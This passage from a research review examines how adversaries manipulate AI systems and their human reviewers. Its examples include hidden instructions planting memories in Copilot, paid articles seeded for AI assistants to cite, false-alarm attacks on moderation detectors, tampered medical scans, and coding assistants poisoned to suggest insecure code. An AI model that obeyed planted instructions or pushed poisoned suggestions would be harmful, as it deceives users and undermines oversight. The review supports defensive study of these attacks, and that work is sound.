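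Asking users to approve an assistant's actions is also a weak safeguard here, because assistants often update their memory outside the conversation. In a June follow-up, Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical document whose hidden instructions have no visible effect when the user opens it. Days later, an unrelated message leads the assistant to store what the attacker wanted. Copilot now records memory changes in a log that an organisation's security staff can search, so they could find a change the user never saw. Microsoft has not published figures on how many planted memories staff or users discover.

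### Paid articles and scam shops in AI answers

The largest study of real-world manipulation concerns generative engine optimisation, which means publishing material so that AI assistants will cite it. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a Chinese vendor to promote a fictitious company, then used the accounts that published the articles to trace others. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms and classified 466,357 articles from these accounts as paid promotion. The classification is uncertain for individual articles. A person who checked 153 of them agreed with it in 89 percent of cases.

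The accounts look like news outlets or experts but have almost no readers. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers. Their articles seem to be intended for software. Tang and colleagues put buyers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 20 percent including copies on other sites and all pages that name the client, though some of the latter may be independent coverage.

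In a second set of questions, the answers named the network's clients 52 percent of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68 percent of the time. The clients' rate is high for lesser-known brands, but it does not prove that the articles caused the mentions. The study has no comparison group of similar brands that had not paid, and clients with more articles were not named more often. However, in the first set of questions, answers named the client 59 percent of the time when a cited page named it and 15 percent of the time when none did.

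In March 2026, a Chinese television programme showed a vendor getting major assistants to recommend a made-up product as the best in its category within days. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect, because a made-up product has no genuine coverage that could explain the recommendations. However, a single demonstration does not show how often the method works.

Shoppers who check the sources may mistake one advertising campaign for many separate opinions. For one bicycle brand, the network published 1,185 articles, many of them ranking it as the "king" of its field. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant to rank bicycle makers, 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the brand or that ranking in their titles.

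A moderator who reads one article at a time has a similar problem, because each article looks ordinary. Titles that rank or recommend products appeared on 86 percent of the cited pages linked to the network or its clients, but also on 49 percent of the others. Among the 1,580 pages in the first set of answers, a filter based on such titles would flag about 270 of the linked pages and about 620 others. Coordinated behavior across accounts is a clearer sign. After one Bilibili account promoted a client, another typically followed within about 24 hours, compared with about 90 hours if the timing had been random. Only someone who can see many accounts at once can use this evidence, so Tang and colleagues recommend that platforms examine accounts as well as text.

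The network's articles also changed after the programme, which had used ranked lists as its example. On Bilibili, the share of promotional articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50 percent in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026. That September, many of the new articles for the bicycle brand warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then presented the brand's "real" position. A shopper who had learned to distrust ranked lists could easily have trusted these articles more. The timing doesn't prove that the vendors were avoiding detection.

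Scam shops can also appear in AI answers without anyone having manipulated the AI. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Risky sites, including imitations of real shops, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 percent recommended it and only 9 percent warned against it. The scammers may have aimed these sites at people or ordinary search engines rather than at chatbots. The test included no shoppers, so it doesn't show how many would recognise the sites as risky.

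### False warnings that waste a moderator's time

An adversary can also attack the system that warns human moderators. Many websites use a program called a classifier to sort posts, for example into acceptable posts and hate speech. A second program, the detector, can check whether someone has altered a post's wording to fool the classifier, and pass suspicious posts to a human moderator. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) added words to texts so that the detector raised an alarm while the classifier still gave the right label. The moderator then sees a warning about a post that the classifier has labeled correctly.

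Rusert tested an attack that adds words to texts against three detectors, using news articles and film reviews. The detectors' accuracy fell by an average of 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and the set of texts. The classifiers became slightly more accurate, because the attack rejected any added word that would have changed the classifier's label. The attack worked best on short texts, where one extra word makes more difference. The attacker must be able to query both the detector and the classifier and see their confidence scores, which a website could withhold.

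Suppose a site receives 1,000 posts a day, 20 of which are real attempts to fool the classifier. The detector catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980, so a moderator gets 65 warnings, about a quarter of them justified. An adversary then adds 300 altered posts, and the detector flags 65 percent of them, about the rate for one of Rusert's detectors on news articles. The moderator now gets 260 warnings in all, and only 6 percent of them concern real attempts. At three minutes each, checking them takes 13 hours instead of just over three. The detector still catches the same 16 posts, but the moderator may not reach them or may have stopped taking the warnings seriously.

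RedHerring is one of the few attacks of this kind that researchers have also tested on people. Three annotators judged whether an attack was under way in 40 RedHerring texts, 40 texts from ordinary attacks, which are meant to fool the classifier, and 40 unaltered texts. They could see each text and the output of both the classifier and the detector. They agreed with the detector on 41 percent of the RedHerring texts, 67 percent of the ordinary attacks and 87 percent of the unaltered texts.

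The low figure for RedHerring is consistent with people overruling such warnings. But an adversary had altered those texts, so an annotator who dismissed the warning was right about the classifier's label but missed the tampering. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another. Rusert did not follow them over time, so the test does not show whether repeated false warnings make moderators ignore true ones, as the cry-wolf effect in the U.S. Army's manual would predict.

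As a simple defence, the site can ignore the detector when the classifier is very confident, since ordinary attacks tend to lower the classifier's confidence and RedHerring does not. On news articles, this raised one detector's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 35 to 83 percent, but lowered its detection rate for ordinary attacks from 97 to 89 percent. This would spare moderators most of the false warnings, but an attack that fools the classifier without lowering its confidence would no longer trigger a warning.

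## Experiments in which people examine tampered material

Few attack experiments include the people who are supposed to notice the attack. Some of the best exceptions are in medicine, because researchers can show a doctor and an AI the same altered scan and know exactly what they changed.

### Cancers added to and removed from CT scans

A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices that show the inside of the body. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) trained software to add lung cancers to such scans, or remove them, while matching the surrounding tissue. Three radiologists diagnosed 80 scans, 60 of them altered, and spent about ten minutes on each. They did not know the purpose of the experiment or that the set included altered scans. An AI that had won a million-dollar contest in diagnosing lung cancer analyzed the same scans. The table shows how many scans each radiologist and the AI classified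 as showing cancer.

| Scans | Radiologist with 2 years' experience | With 5 years | With 7 years | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 genuine, without cancer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI was right about only 4 of the 60 altered scans, so using it to check a radiologist's work would have corrected at most four diagnoses. When the researchers asked the radiologists afterwards, only one mentioned anything odd, some noise in the area of one removed cancer, so their few correct answers do not mean that they noticed the tampering. The radiologists thought a third of the false cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and those with more experience rated the false cancers as more dangerous.

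Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. This time 70 percent of the added cancers deceived them, down from about 99 percent, partly because one radiologist recognised a pattern that several fakes shared. The warning hardly helped with removals. Together, the radiologists identified 2 of 30 removals and wrongly reported another 5 at 23 healthy places that the software had not touched. Unlike an added cancer, a removal leaves nothing to draw attention to the altered spot.

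Crude fakes were much easier to catch. One of the radiologists examined ten genuine scans and ten into which the researchers had pasted a ready-made tumour without fitting it to its surroundings. The radiologist caught all ten fakes but also rejected three genuine scans.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely in their diagnoses. But that agreement is weak evidence of how well other radiologists would spot tampering, and only one of the three noticed the pattern in the fakes.

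### Training radiologists on altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested whether practice helps people detect tampered images. Their software added cancerous tissue to mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) or removed it from them. Five breast radiologists labeled each image real, not real or uncertain. They could infer from these options that some images might be fake, but nobody told them how many to expect.

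The radiologists first judged 436 images, half of them altered, at an average of 7 to 19 seconds each. They then studied 100 pairs, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between the two, and judged 440 new images. The table compares their results before and after this training. An answer of "uncertain" about a genuine image counts as a false alarm, and d′ is calculated from the two rates.

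| Experience | Detection rate, before and after | False alarm rate, before and after | d′, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 6%, 15% | 1.0, 0.5 |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 35%, 51% | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | under 1%, 3% | at least 2.2, 1.9 |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 6%, 5% | 2.1, 2.2 |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 39%, 35% | 0.1, −0.2 |

Zhou and colleagues considered the training promising because two radiologists caught more fakes afterwards. But the one with 13 years' experience also flagged more genuine images, by about the same amount, and so had only become more suspicious. The one with 12 years' experience caught another 16 percent of the fakes and raised about six more false alarms, which would be a worthwhile trade-off in many hospitals. Greater suspicion could explain that gain too, though, and a handful of images is too few to show whether this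 radiologist had also become better at telling fake images from genuine ones.

In an earlier session, the radiologists judged 100 images without knowing that all were genuine, and on average they called 29 percent of them false or uncertain. That figure fell to 17 percent once the set included fakes, perhaps because the radiologists could then compare the genuine images with fake ones.

Altered images also misled an AI trained to diagnose breast cancer, reversing its diagnosis for 251 (69 percent) of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly. Removing a cancer from an image reversed the diagnosis in 42 of 44 cases. The AI's failure rate is not directly comparable with the radiologists', because the AI was asked to diagnose cancer and the radiologists to recognise tampering. Zhou and colleagues did not report how often an image fooled both, which a hospital would need to know before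 relying on radiologists to catch what the AI missed.

### X-rays made with general-purpose AI

The researchers in these early experiments had to train their own software to make the fakes, but anyone can now ask a commercial AI model for an X-ray. Tordjman and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, gave 17 radiologists from six countries 154 X-rays, half of them made with ChatGPT. The radiologists first assessed image quality and made diagnoses without knowing the purpose of the study. Only seven of the 17, or 41 percent, realised that some images came from an AI. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* wrongly reports the 41 percent as the share of fake images that the radiologists identified.

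After learning about the fakes, the radiologists correctly classified 75 percent of the images as real or fake, with individual scores from 58 to 92 percent. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by a specialised medical image generator, they averaged 70 percent. Their medical skill did not prevent these errors, as JUCM, a journal of urgent-care medicine, reports that they diagnosed both fake and genuine images with about 92 percent accuracy. The fakes therefore showed illness as clearly as real X-rays do.

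Four AI models classified the same images. On the first set, GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, was correct for 85 percent of images, OpenAI's later GPT-5 for 83 percent, Meta's model for 59 percent and Google's for 56 percent. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But if a model is best at recognising images made by its own company's models, an adversary can make fakes with a different company's model from the one the hospital uses for checking.

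The most relevant test of tampering uses genuine images that an AI has edited. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 1,600 chest X-rays one at a time, 1,280 of them synthetic. The radiologists knew they were looking for AI images, but not how many there were. They detected 56 percent of the images that an AI had created from a written description, but only 34 percent of those in which it had added a disease to a healthy person's X-ray. The false alarm rate was 7.6 percent, so sensitivity (d′) was about 1.6 for the images created from descriptions and 1.0 for the edited X-rays.

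Wang and colleagues then paired each edited image that a radiologist had missed with a genuine X-ray of the same disease and asked the radiologist which was fake. The radiologists chose correctly in 82 percent of cases. Some of this improvement comes from the format, because they knew that exactly one image in each pair was fake and could be right half the time by guessing. In theory, someone with a d′ of 1.0 would get 76 percent of ordinary pairs right. But these pairs were harder, since the same radiologist had already missed the fake once, so the comparison itself probably helped too.

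Other recent results depend heavily on how realistic the fakes were. *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025) found that radiologists recognised 74 percent of synthetic X-rays and 86 percent of genuine ones (d′ = 1.7), and concluded that image generators did not yet produce very realistic images. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025) had gastroenterologists sort images into real, digitally modified and synthetic. Their accuracy was 61 percent, and they found synthetic images from one older method easy to spot and those from a newer one hard.

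*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) examines AI models that still report a diseased area after editing software has erased it. Specialists viewed the images separately, so that the researchers could score the models on pictures in which no specialist still saw the disease. A model that still reports the disease in those pictures may be right about the patient, but it can't be relying on what the picture now shows, and it has not necessarily detected the removal.

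### Faces, voices and video

Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that pass for real recordings. Most research on how well people detect them has used faces. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still pictures, which had a total of 13,197 participants. Participants were right 56.1 percent of the time, slightly better than chance, and did better on real faces than on fake ones.

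An earlier and larger analysis also covered sound, text and video. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled results from 86,155 people and found that accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That does not mean everyone was guessing, because the studies varied too much for a single average to mean much. According to the preprint, *As good as chance*, average accuracy for sound was 62 percent, with an uncertainty range of 38 to 83 percent.

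People sometimes do far better than software. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), participants and automated detectors judged five-second videos of faces made with recent methods. People rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video 93 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for one of the stronger detectors. People caught 71 percent of the fakes, and almost 99 percent of the videos they flagged were fake. If half the videos were genuine, the false alarm rate was about 0.8 percent and d′ was about 3. The paper reports a d′ of 7.01, which must be a mistake or a different measure, because with that detection rate it would mean less than one false alarm in a billion genuine videos.

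Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, also found that people outperformed detectors. People and software tended to be wrong about different videos, so combining their judgements worked better than either alone. With the CT scans, the radiologists and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, probably because both were looking for cancer and the altered scans showed it convincingly. A video detector may rely on fine traces in the image that compression destroys, while a person may notice an odd movement of the mouth.

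In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had the same people judge whether faces and voices were AI-generated. Participants did better than chance on both, but skill at one did not carry over to the other. An organisation that chose its reviewers by testing them on photographs could therefore not assume that they would also recognise a fake phone call.

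### Fake reviews, from hired writers to language models

Fake product reviews have no visual flaws, such as strange shadows or unnatural bones, for readers to notice. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 online workers a dollar each to praise a Chicago hotel as if they had stayed there. The researchers mixed these reviews with five-star ones from TripAdvisor, and three students judged whether each of 160 reviews, half of them fake, was genuine. The last two rows of the table combine the students' answers.

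| Who flagged the review | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 36% | 13% | 62% | 0.8 |
| Second student | 19% | 5% | 57% | 0.8 |
| Third student | 36% | 30% | 53% | 0.2 |
| At least two of them | 24% | 8% | 58% | 0.7 |
| At least one of them | 61% | 40% | 61% | 0.5 |

The first two students were equally good at telling fake reviews from real ones, but the first was more accurate, only because the second believed nearly every review. Ott and colleagues repeated the test after telling judges what share of the reviews was fake. The judges became less trusting but hardly more accurate.

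A program trained on labelled examples reached almost 90 percent accuracy. It had an advantage because the students received no examples, while it had trained on fakes written for the same task by the same pool of workers. Later work added negative reviews. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports that people correctly classified 57 percent of the positive reviews and 61 percent of the negative ones, and that software again did better on both.

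Language models have since made fake reviews much easier to write. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had a ChatGPT model imitate the style of Amazon reviews, including their spelling mistakes. They showed 25 of its reviews and 25 genuine ones to 300 British adults, who identified them correctly 50.8 percent of the time, close to chance. Language models judging the same reviews did no better and sometimes did worse.

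The people and the models made different mistakes. People were too suspicious of praise and especially likely to believe fake complaints, which helps a seller trying to damage a competitor. The models tended to classify reviews as genuine and were influenced by superficial features such as length. Combining their judgments would still not help much, because neither group could tell real reviews from fake ones. A detector trained specifically on fake reviews might do better. Meng and colleagues mention one that did, but also evidence that such detectors can fail on text written by an unfamiliar model.

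### Better judgement or more suspicion

Warnings help mainly by making people consider that material might be fake. In the study by Tordjman and colleagues, 10 of the 17 radiologists did not mention AI images until the researchers did. It is unclear how much of the later improvement came from greater sensitivity and how much from a lower threshold for calling an image fake, because the radiologists were not judging whether images were genuine before the warning. Once people are making that judgment, further encouragement seems to add little. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) describes an experiment with political videos in which participants did only slightly better than chance even with warnings or incentives.

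Training is harder to assess because many studies report only accuracy. In the analysis by Stockner and colleagues, participants were 62.2 percent accurate in experiments meant to improve the detection of fake faces, compared with 56.1 percent overall. The first two students in the hotel experiment had a similar gap in accuracy, 62 percent against 57, even though their sensitivity was the same. Some or all of the gain with faces may therefore come from greater suspicion.

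Some training probably improves sensitivity. In 2022, nine cardiologists who had never heard of the technique behind a set of synthetic heart images scored close to chance, then about 20 percent better on a second test, according to *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*. If the test had equal numbers of real and synthetic images, greater suspicion alone could not explain the improvement, because someone who can't tell them apart would average 50 percent no matter how many they called synthetic. But what the cardiologists learned may apply to only one image generator. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release on the Tordjman study, lists overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines as signs of a fake. An adversary can use the same list to discard images that show these signs.

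Professional experience made little difference. Tordjman and colleagues found no link between years of practice and accuracy, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. Level of training did not matter for the colon images either. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people with an exceptional memory for faces are only slightly better than others at spotting artificial ones. These studies show that more years of experience after a medical education add little. They do not show what the education itself adds, because none of them gave specialists and untrained people the same medical images.

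Asking several people helps if each can detect some fakes and they make different mistakes. When the radiologists in *Eyes Tell the Truth* voted on each X-ray, their accuracy rose to 96.7 percent, but the three students' majority vote was less accurate than the best student alone.

Specialised software can detect fakes that people miss. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) compared a new detector with a radiologist, a pathologist and a gastroenterologist on sets of 50 real and 50 synthetic images. The detector identified the fakes far more reliably because it used low-level traces of image generation that people do not see. Such tools can also be wrong, and *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* notes that following them sometimes leads people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

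A digital signature can expose tampering without anyone having to judge the picture. The scanner attaches a code calculated from the image, and the viewing software checks whether the image still matches it. Mirsky and colleagues recommended this in 2019, when the standard format for medical images already allowed it but they had not seen a hospital use it. RSNA and Wang and colleagues were still recommending signatures in 2026. A signature reveals a change made after the scanner has signed the image, however convincing, but does not protect against a physical decoy such as the plywood launcher.

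### When fakes are rare and mistakes have consequences

At least half of the images or reviews in most of these tests were fake, and in the study by Wang and colleagues 80 percent were. If an adversary edited 10 of a hospital's 10,000 X-rays, radiologists who performed as they did in that study would catch three of the ten and wrongly flag about 760 genuine ones, so fewer than one in 200 of their warnings would be correct.

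No hospital would accept that, so radiologists would become less suspicious. If judging an edited image correctly mattered 100 times as much as judging a genuine one correctly, a radiologist with a d′ of 1.0 who used the best threshold from the formula would flag only about 28 genuine X-rays, but would detect 4 percent of the edited ones instead of 34 percent.

Wrong answers in these experiments also had no consequences. In a hospital, a false alarm may mean another dose of radiation for the patient, while a missed fake may lead to unnecessary surgery. It is hard to predict which risk would influence doctors more. Doctors would also have information that the experiments left out. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier scans and the patient's history can expose an image that belongs to somebody else. Those records are less useful when the adversary has changed one small area of the patient's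 own scan, though a repeat scan would show the true state of the lung.

The medical studies had few participants, and these differed widely. Wang and colleagues collected 6,400 judgements from only four people, so the results measure those four precisely but are only a rough guide to radiologists in general. The experiment on Amazon reviews had 300 participants, but they all read the same 25 fakes from one model, and a different 25 might have been easier or harder to spot.

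Wang and colleagues included every image the AI produced, good or bad, but a real adversary can select the most convincing. For example, someone who needs a single fake X-ray for an insurance claim can make 50 and submit the best.

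## Experiments in which people check AI advice

Most of the people who examined altered scans, faces and reviews judged them without seeing an AI's answer. Someone checking AI advice usually starts from that answer, which may influence what they see. To measure that influence, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it. In most of these experiments, the wrong advice is random. Only a few studies, all of them with programmers, used advice designed to do harm, as an adversary's would be.

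### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. After answering, most received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

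In the five easier rounds, people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice by eye. Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in these rounds.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Modelled chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

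The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the rounds, but the AI was wrong in only about half of them. The last row comes from a statistical model of the rounds with wrong advice, so its figures are about twice as high. That row better indicates how often a reviewer would accept a false candidate.

Even those figures include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they had nothing to change. During practice, the public had been right 52 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing, and the cadets 77 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, then when the AI contradicted a right answer, the public gave in about 35 percent of the time and the cadets about 11 percent.

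The totals cast doubt on the interpretation by Kahn and colleagues, who describe the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. If half the advice was right, the public received right advice in about 796 rounds and kept their first answer in 718 of them, or 90 percent. Most of those people had presumably been right already and agreed with the AI. On the same assumption, right advice corrected only about 80 of the public's answers, while wrong advice led them to change 143 right answers to wrong ones. For the cadets, right advice corrected about 30 answers and wrong advice spoiled about 20.

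It is unclear what protected the cadets. They were better at the task than the public, knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, three years later. Kahn and colleagues think military education may have helped, but in their model neither practice scores nor experience with AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so some of the apparent automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

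An enemy that painted its aircraft to look friendly would mislead both the AI and the cadet with the same picture, whereas random AI errors do not change the picture. The experiment also did not test whether people act when the AI raises no alert, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

The public's answers came from an earlier survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), which tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer on an AI's advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But they counted every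 change, including changes from wrong to right, so the most experienced group may have been more discerning or just more stubborn. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

### When there is nothing left to check

People can be much easier to mislead when they cannot look again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had been. A robot offered a second opinion, which was random, though participants did not know this. The participant then gave a final answer and decided whether to fire a missile.

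When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 72 percent before they heard from the robot and fell to 54 percent in the cases where it disagreed. Those who reversed their judgement had been less sure of their first answer than those who kept it, and they were no surer afterwards, so they seem to have followed the robot without being convinced.

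It is sensible for someone who remembers the picture poorly to defer to an adviser if the adviser is reliable. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they received no feedback to help them judge its accuracy. A reviewer who sees only a label and a score on a map is in much the same position as those participants, while one who can open a clear photograph is closer to the cadets.

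### How a good record makes errors harder to catch

People check less when a system is usually right. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of the research, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. They also found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically diagnosis, when the advice was laborious to verify. The evidence is limited, since few of the studies reported a statistical comparison with people who had no automation.

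*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The correct suggestions probably improved accuracy, so these gaps overstate how much the wrong ones reduced it compared with working alone.

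Participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged, and acted on alerts that were wrong. Correct alerts greatly reduced their errors, so the software was still useful. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are reportedly most inclined to stop looking when a machine advises that a case is normal. An adversary hiding a launcher wants the system to give similar advice, that nothing unusual is there.

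A more reliable system can be the better choice even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, but an attack can reverse this. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors. Another is wrong in 1 percent of cases, and its reviewers, who have learned to trust it, catch only 20 percent. Errors get through in 4 percent of cases with the first system and 0.8 percent with the second. If an adversary then finds a weakness that makes the second system wrong in 10 percent of cases, errors get through in 8 percent, twice the rate of the first system, at least until the reviewers notice.

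### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). This loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a candidate. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

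Whether people improved on the AI's accuracy depended on who was better at the task. In one set of experiments with the same design, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy and people with 55 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. With pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, reviewers would be least useful against convincing decoys, which they cannot recognise on their own.

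Later evidence is similar, though *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in its studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read newer experiments, all with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked the agents' work only on small samples. Still, almost none of the studies had been in the 2024 analysis, so the agreement between the two analyses is good evidence that the pattern is real.

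These averages do not justify removing the reviewer, because they describe AI systems that nobody was attacking. An adversary can make an AI that is normally better than its reviewer perform much worse on a few chosen cases. The reviewer is then valuable only if they notice that those cases are different.

### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

Coding assistants suggest code that the programmer can accept, change or ignore. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh and colleagues (2023) poisoned the training data of such an assistant so that it would suggest insecure code for particular tasks. They recruited 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' experience. Ten used a version that writes whole passages on request, ten used a version that completes lines as the developer types, and ten had no assistant. Oh and colleagues did not tell the developers about the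 poisoning or that the study concerned security.

The table shows the share of developers whose finished code contained each flaw. The figures in brackets are the share who took the flaw from a poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Assistant that writes passages | Assistant that completes lines | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key fixed in the program | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption setting | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
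| Database query open to manipulation | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Unsafe use of a system command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The poisoned assistants made no clear difference to how often developers wrote a flawed database query, because nine of the ten developers without an assistant made the same mistake. Programmers are therefore unlikely to notice an attacker's flaw if it is one they already tend to introduce themselves. The other three flaws were much more common among developers who used the assistant that writes passages of code.

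Security expertise did not help much. None of the eight security specialists with a poisoned assistant used a secure key, although most were familiar with the general problems when asked afterwards. They had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. One specialist tried to secure every task and replaced two of the unsafe suggestions, but ran into errors while trying to generate a random key and accepted the assistant's fixed key when time ran short.

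A smaller experiment, in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), had a similar result. Ten programmers used a poisoned assistant for one task and a clean one for another. Nine accepted at least one of two planted flaws unchanged, and the tenth made small changes that left a flaw in place. The programmers accepted the poisoned suggestions about as readily as the clean ones.

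Reviewers may fail to detect an attack even when they know about it. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023) explained such attacks to annotators and then had them look for planted markers in 100 pieces of code, 25 of which contained one. The paper concludes that its poisoned samples were indistinguishable from clean ones, because the markers left the code working normally.

Some of the insecure code would probably have appeared without an attacker. Oh and colleagues had no group with a clean assistant, but *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) tested an ordinary assistant with 47 participants. Those with the assistant wrote insecure code more often than those without it in four of five tasks, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. All of these experiments studied only the programmer who wrote the code. Software firms often run automatic checks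 on new code and have a colleague read it, which might catch flaws that the programmer missed.

### Explanations and confidence labels

In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a later re-analysis of the same data, suggests why. Explanations were associated with better results in experiments where people found out after each case whether the answer was right, and with worse results in experiments where they did not. People may need such feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

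An aircrew that bombs a decoy sees a burning vehicle and doesn't find out that the target was fake. An organisation could provide some of this missing feedback by planting test items that it already knows to be real or fake.

*AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its advice. This was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the result. The explanations may also have merely persuaded people to follow the AI more often. If an AI is right nine times in ten, this would raise people's average score but also make them more likely to follow the AI when it is wrong.

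*When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* describes four experiments in which people trusted an AI less when it disagreed with them, but lost less trust if it gave a reason. The experiments did not establish whether the advice was right, so the reason may have preserved unwarranted trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

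Explanations should help reviewers more against attacks that use irrelevant features than against decoys that copy a real target's features. If the explanation shows that the system labelled a launcher "farm truck" because of a blue triangle on the door, the reviewer can see that something is wrong. But if the system labels a plywood decoy "launcher" because of its long tube and four axles, the explanation is accurate, and the reviewer will find both features in the picture because the deceiver added them to make the decoy look like a launcher.

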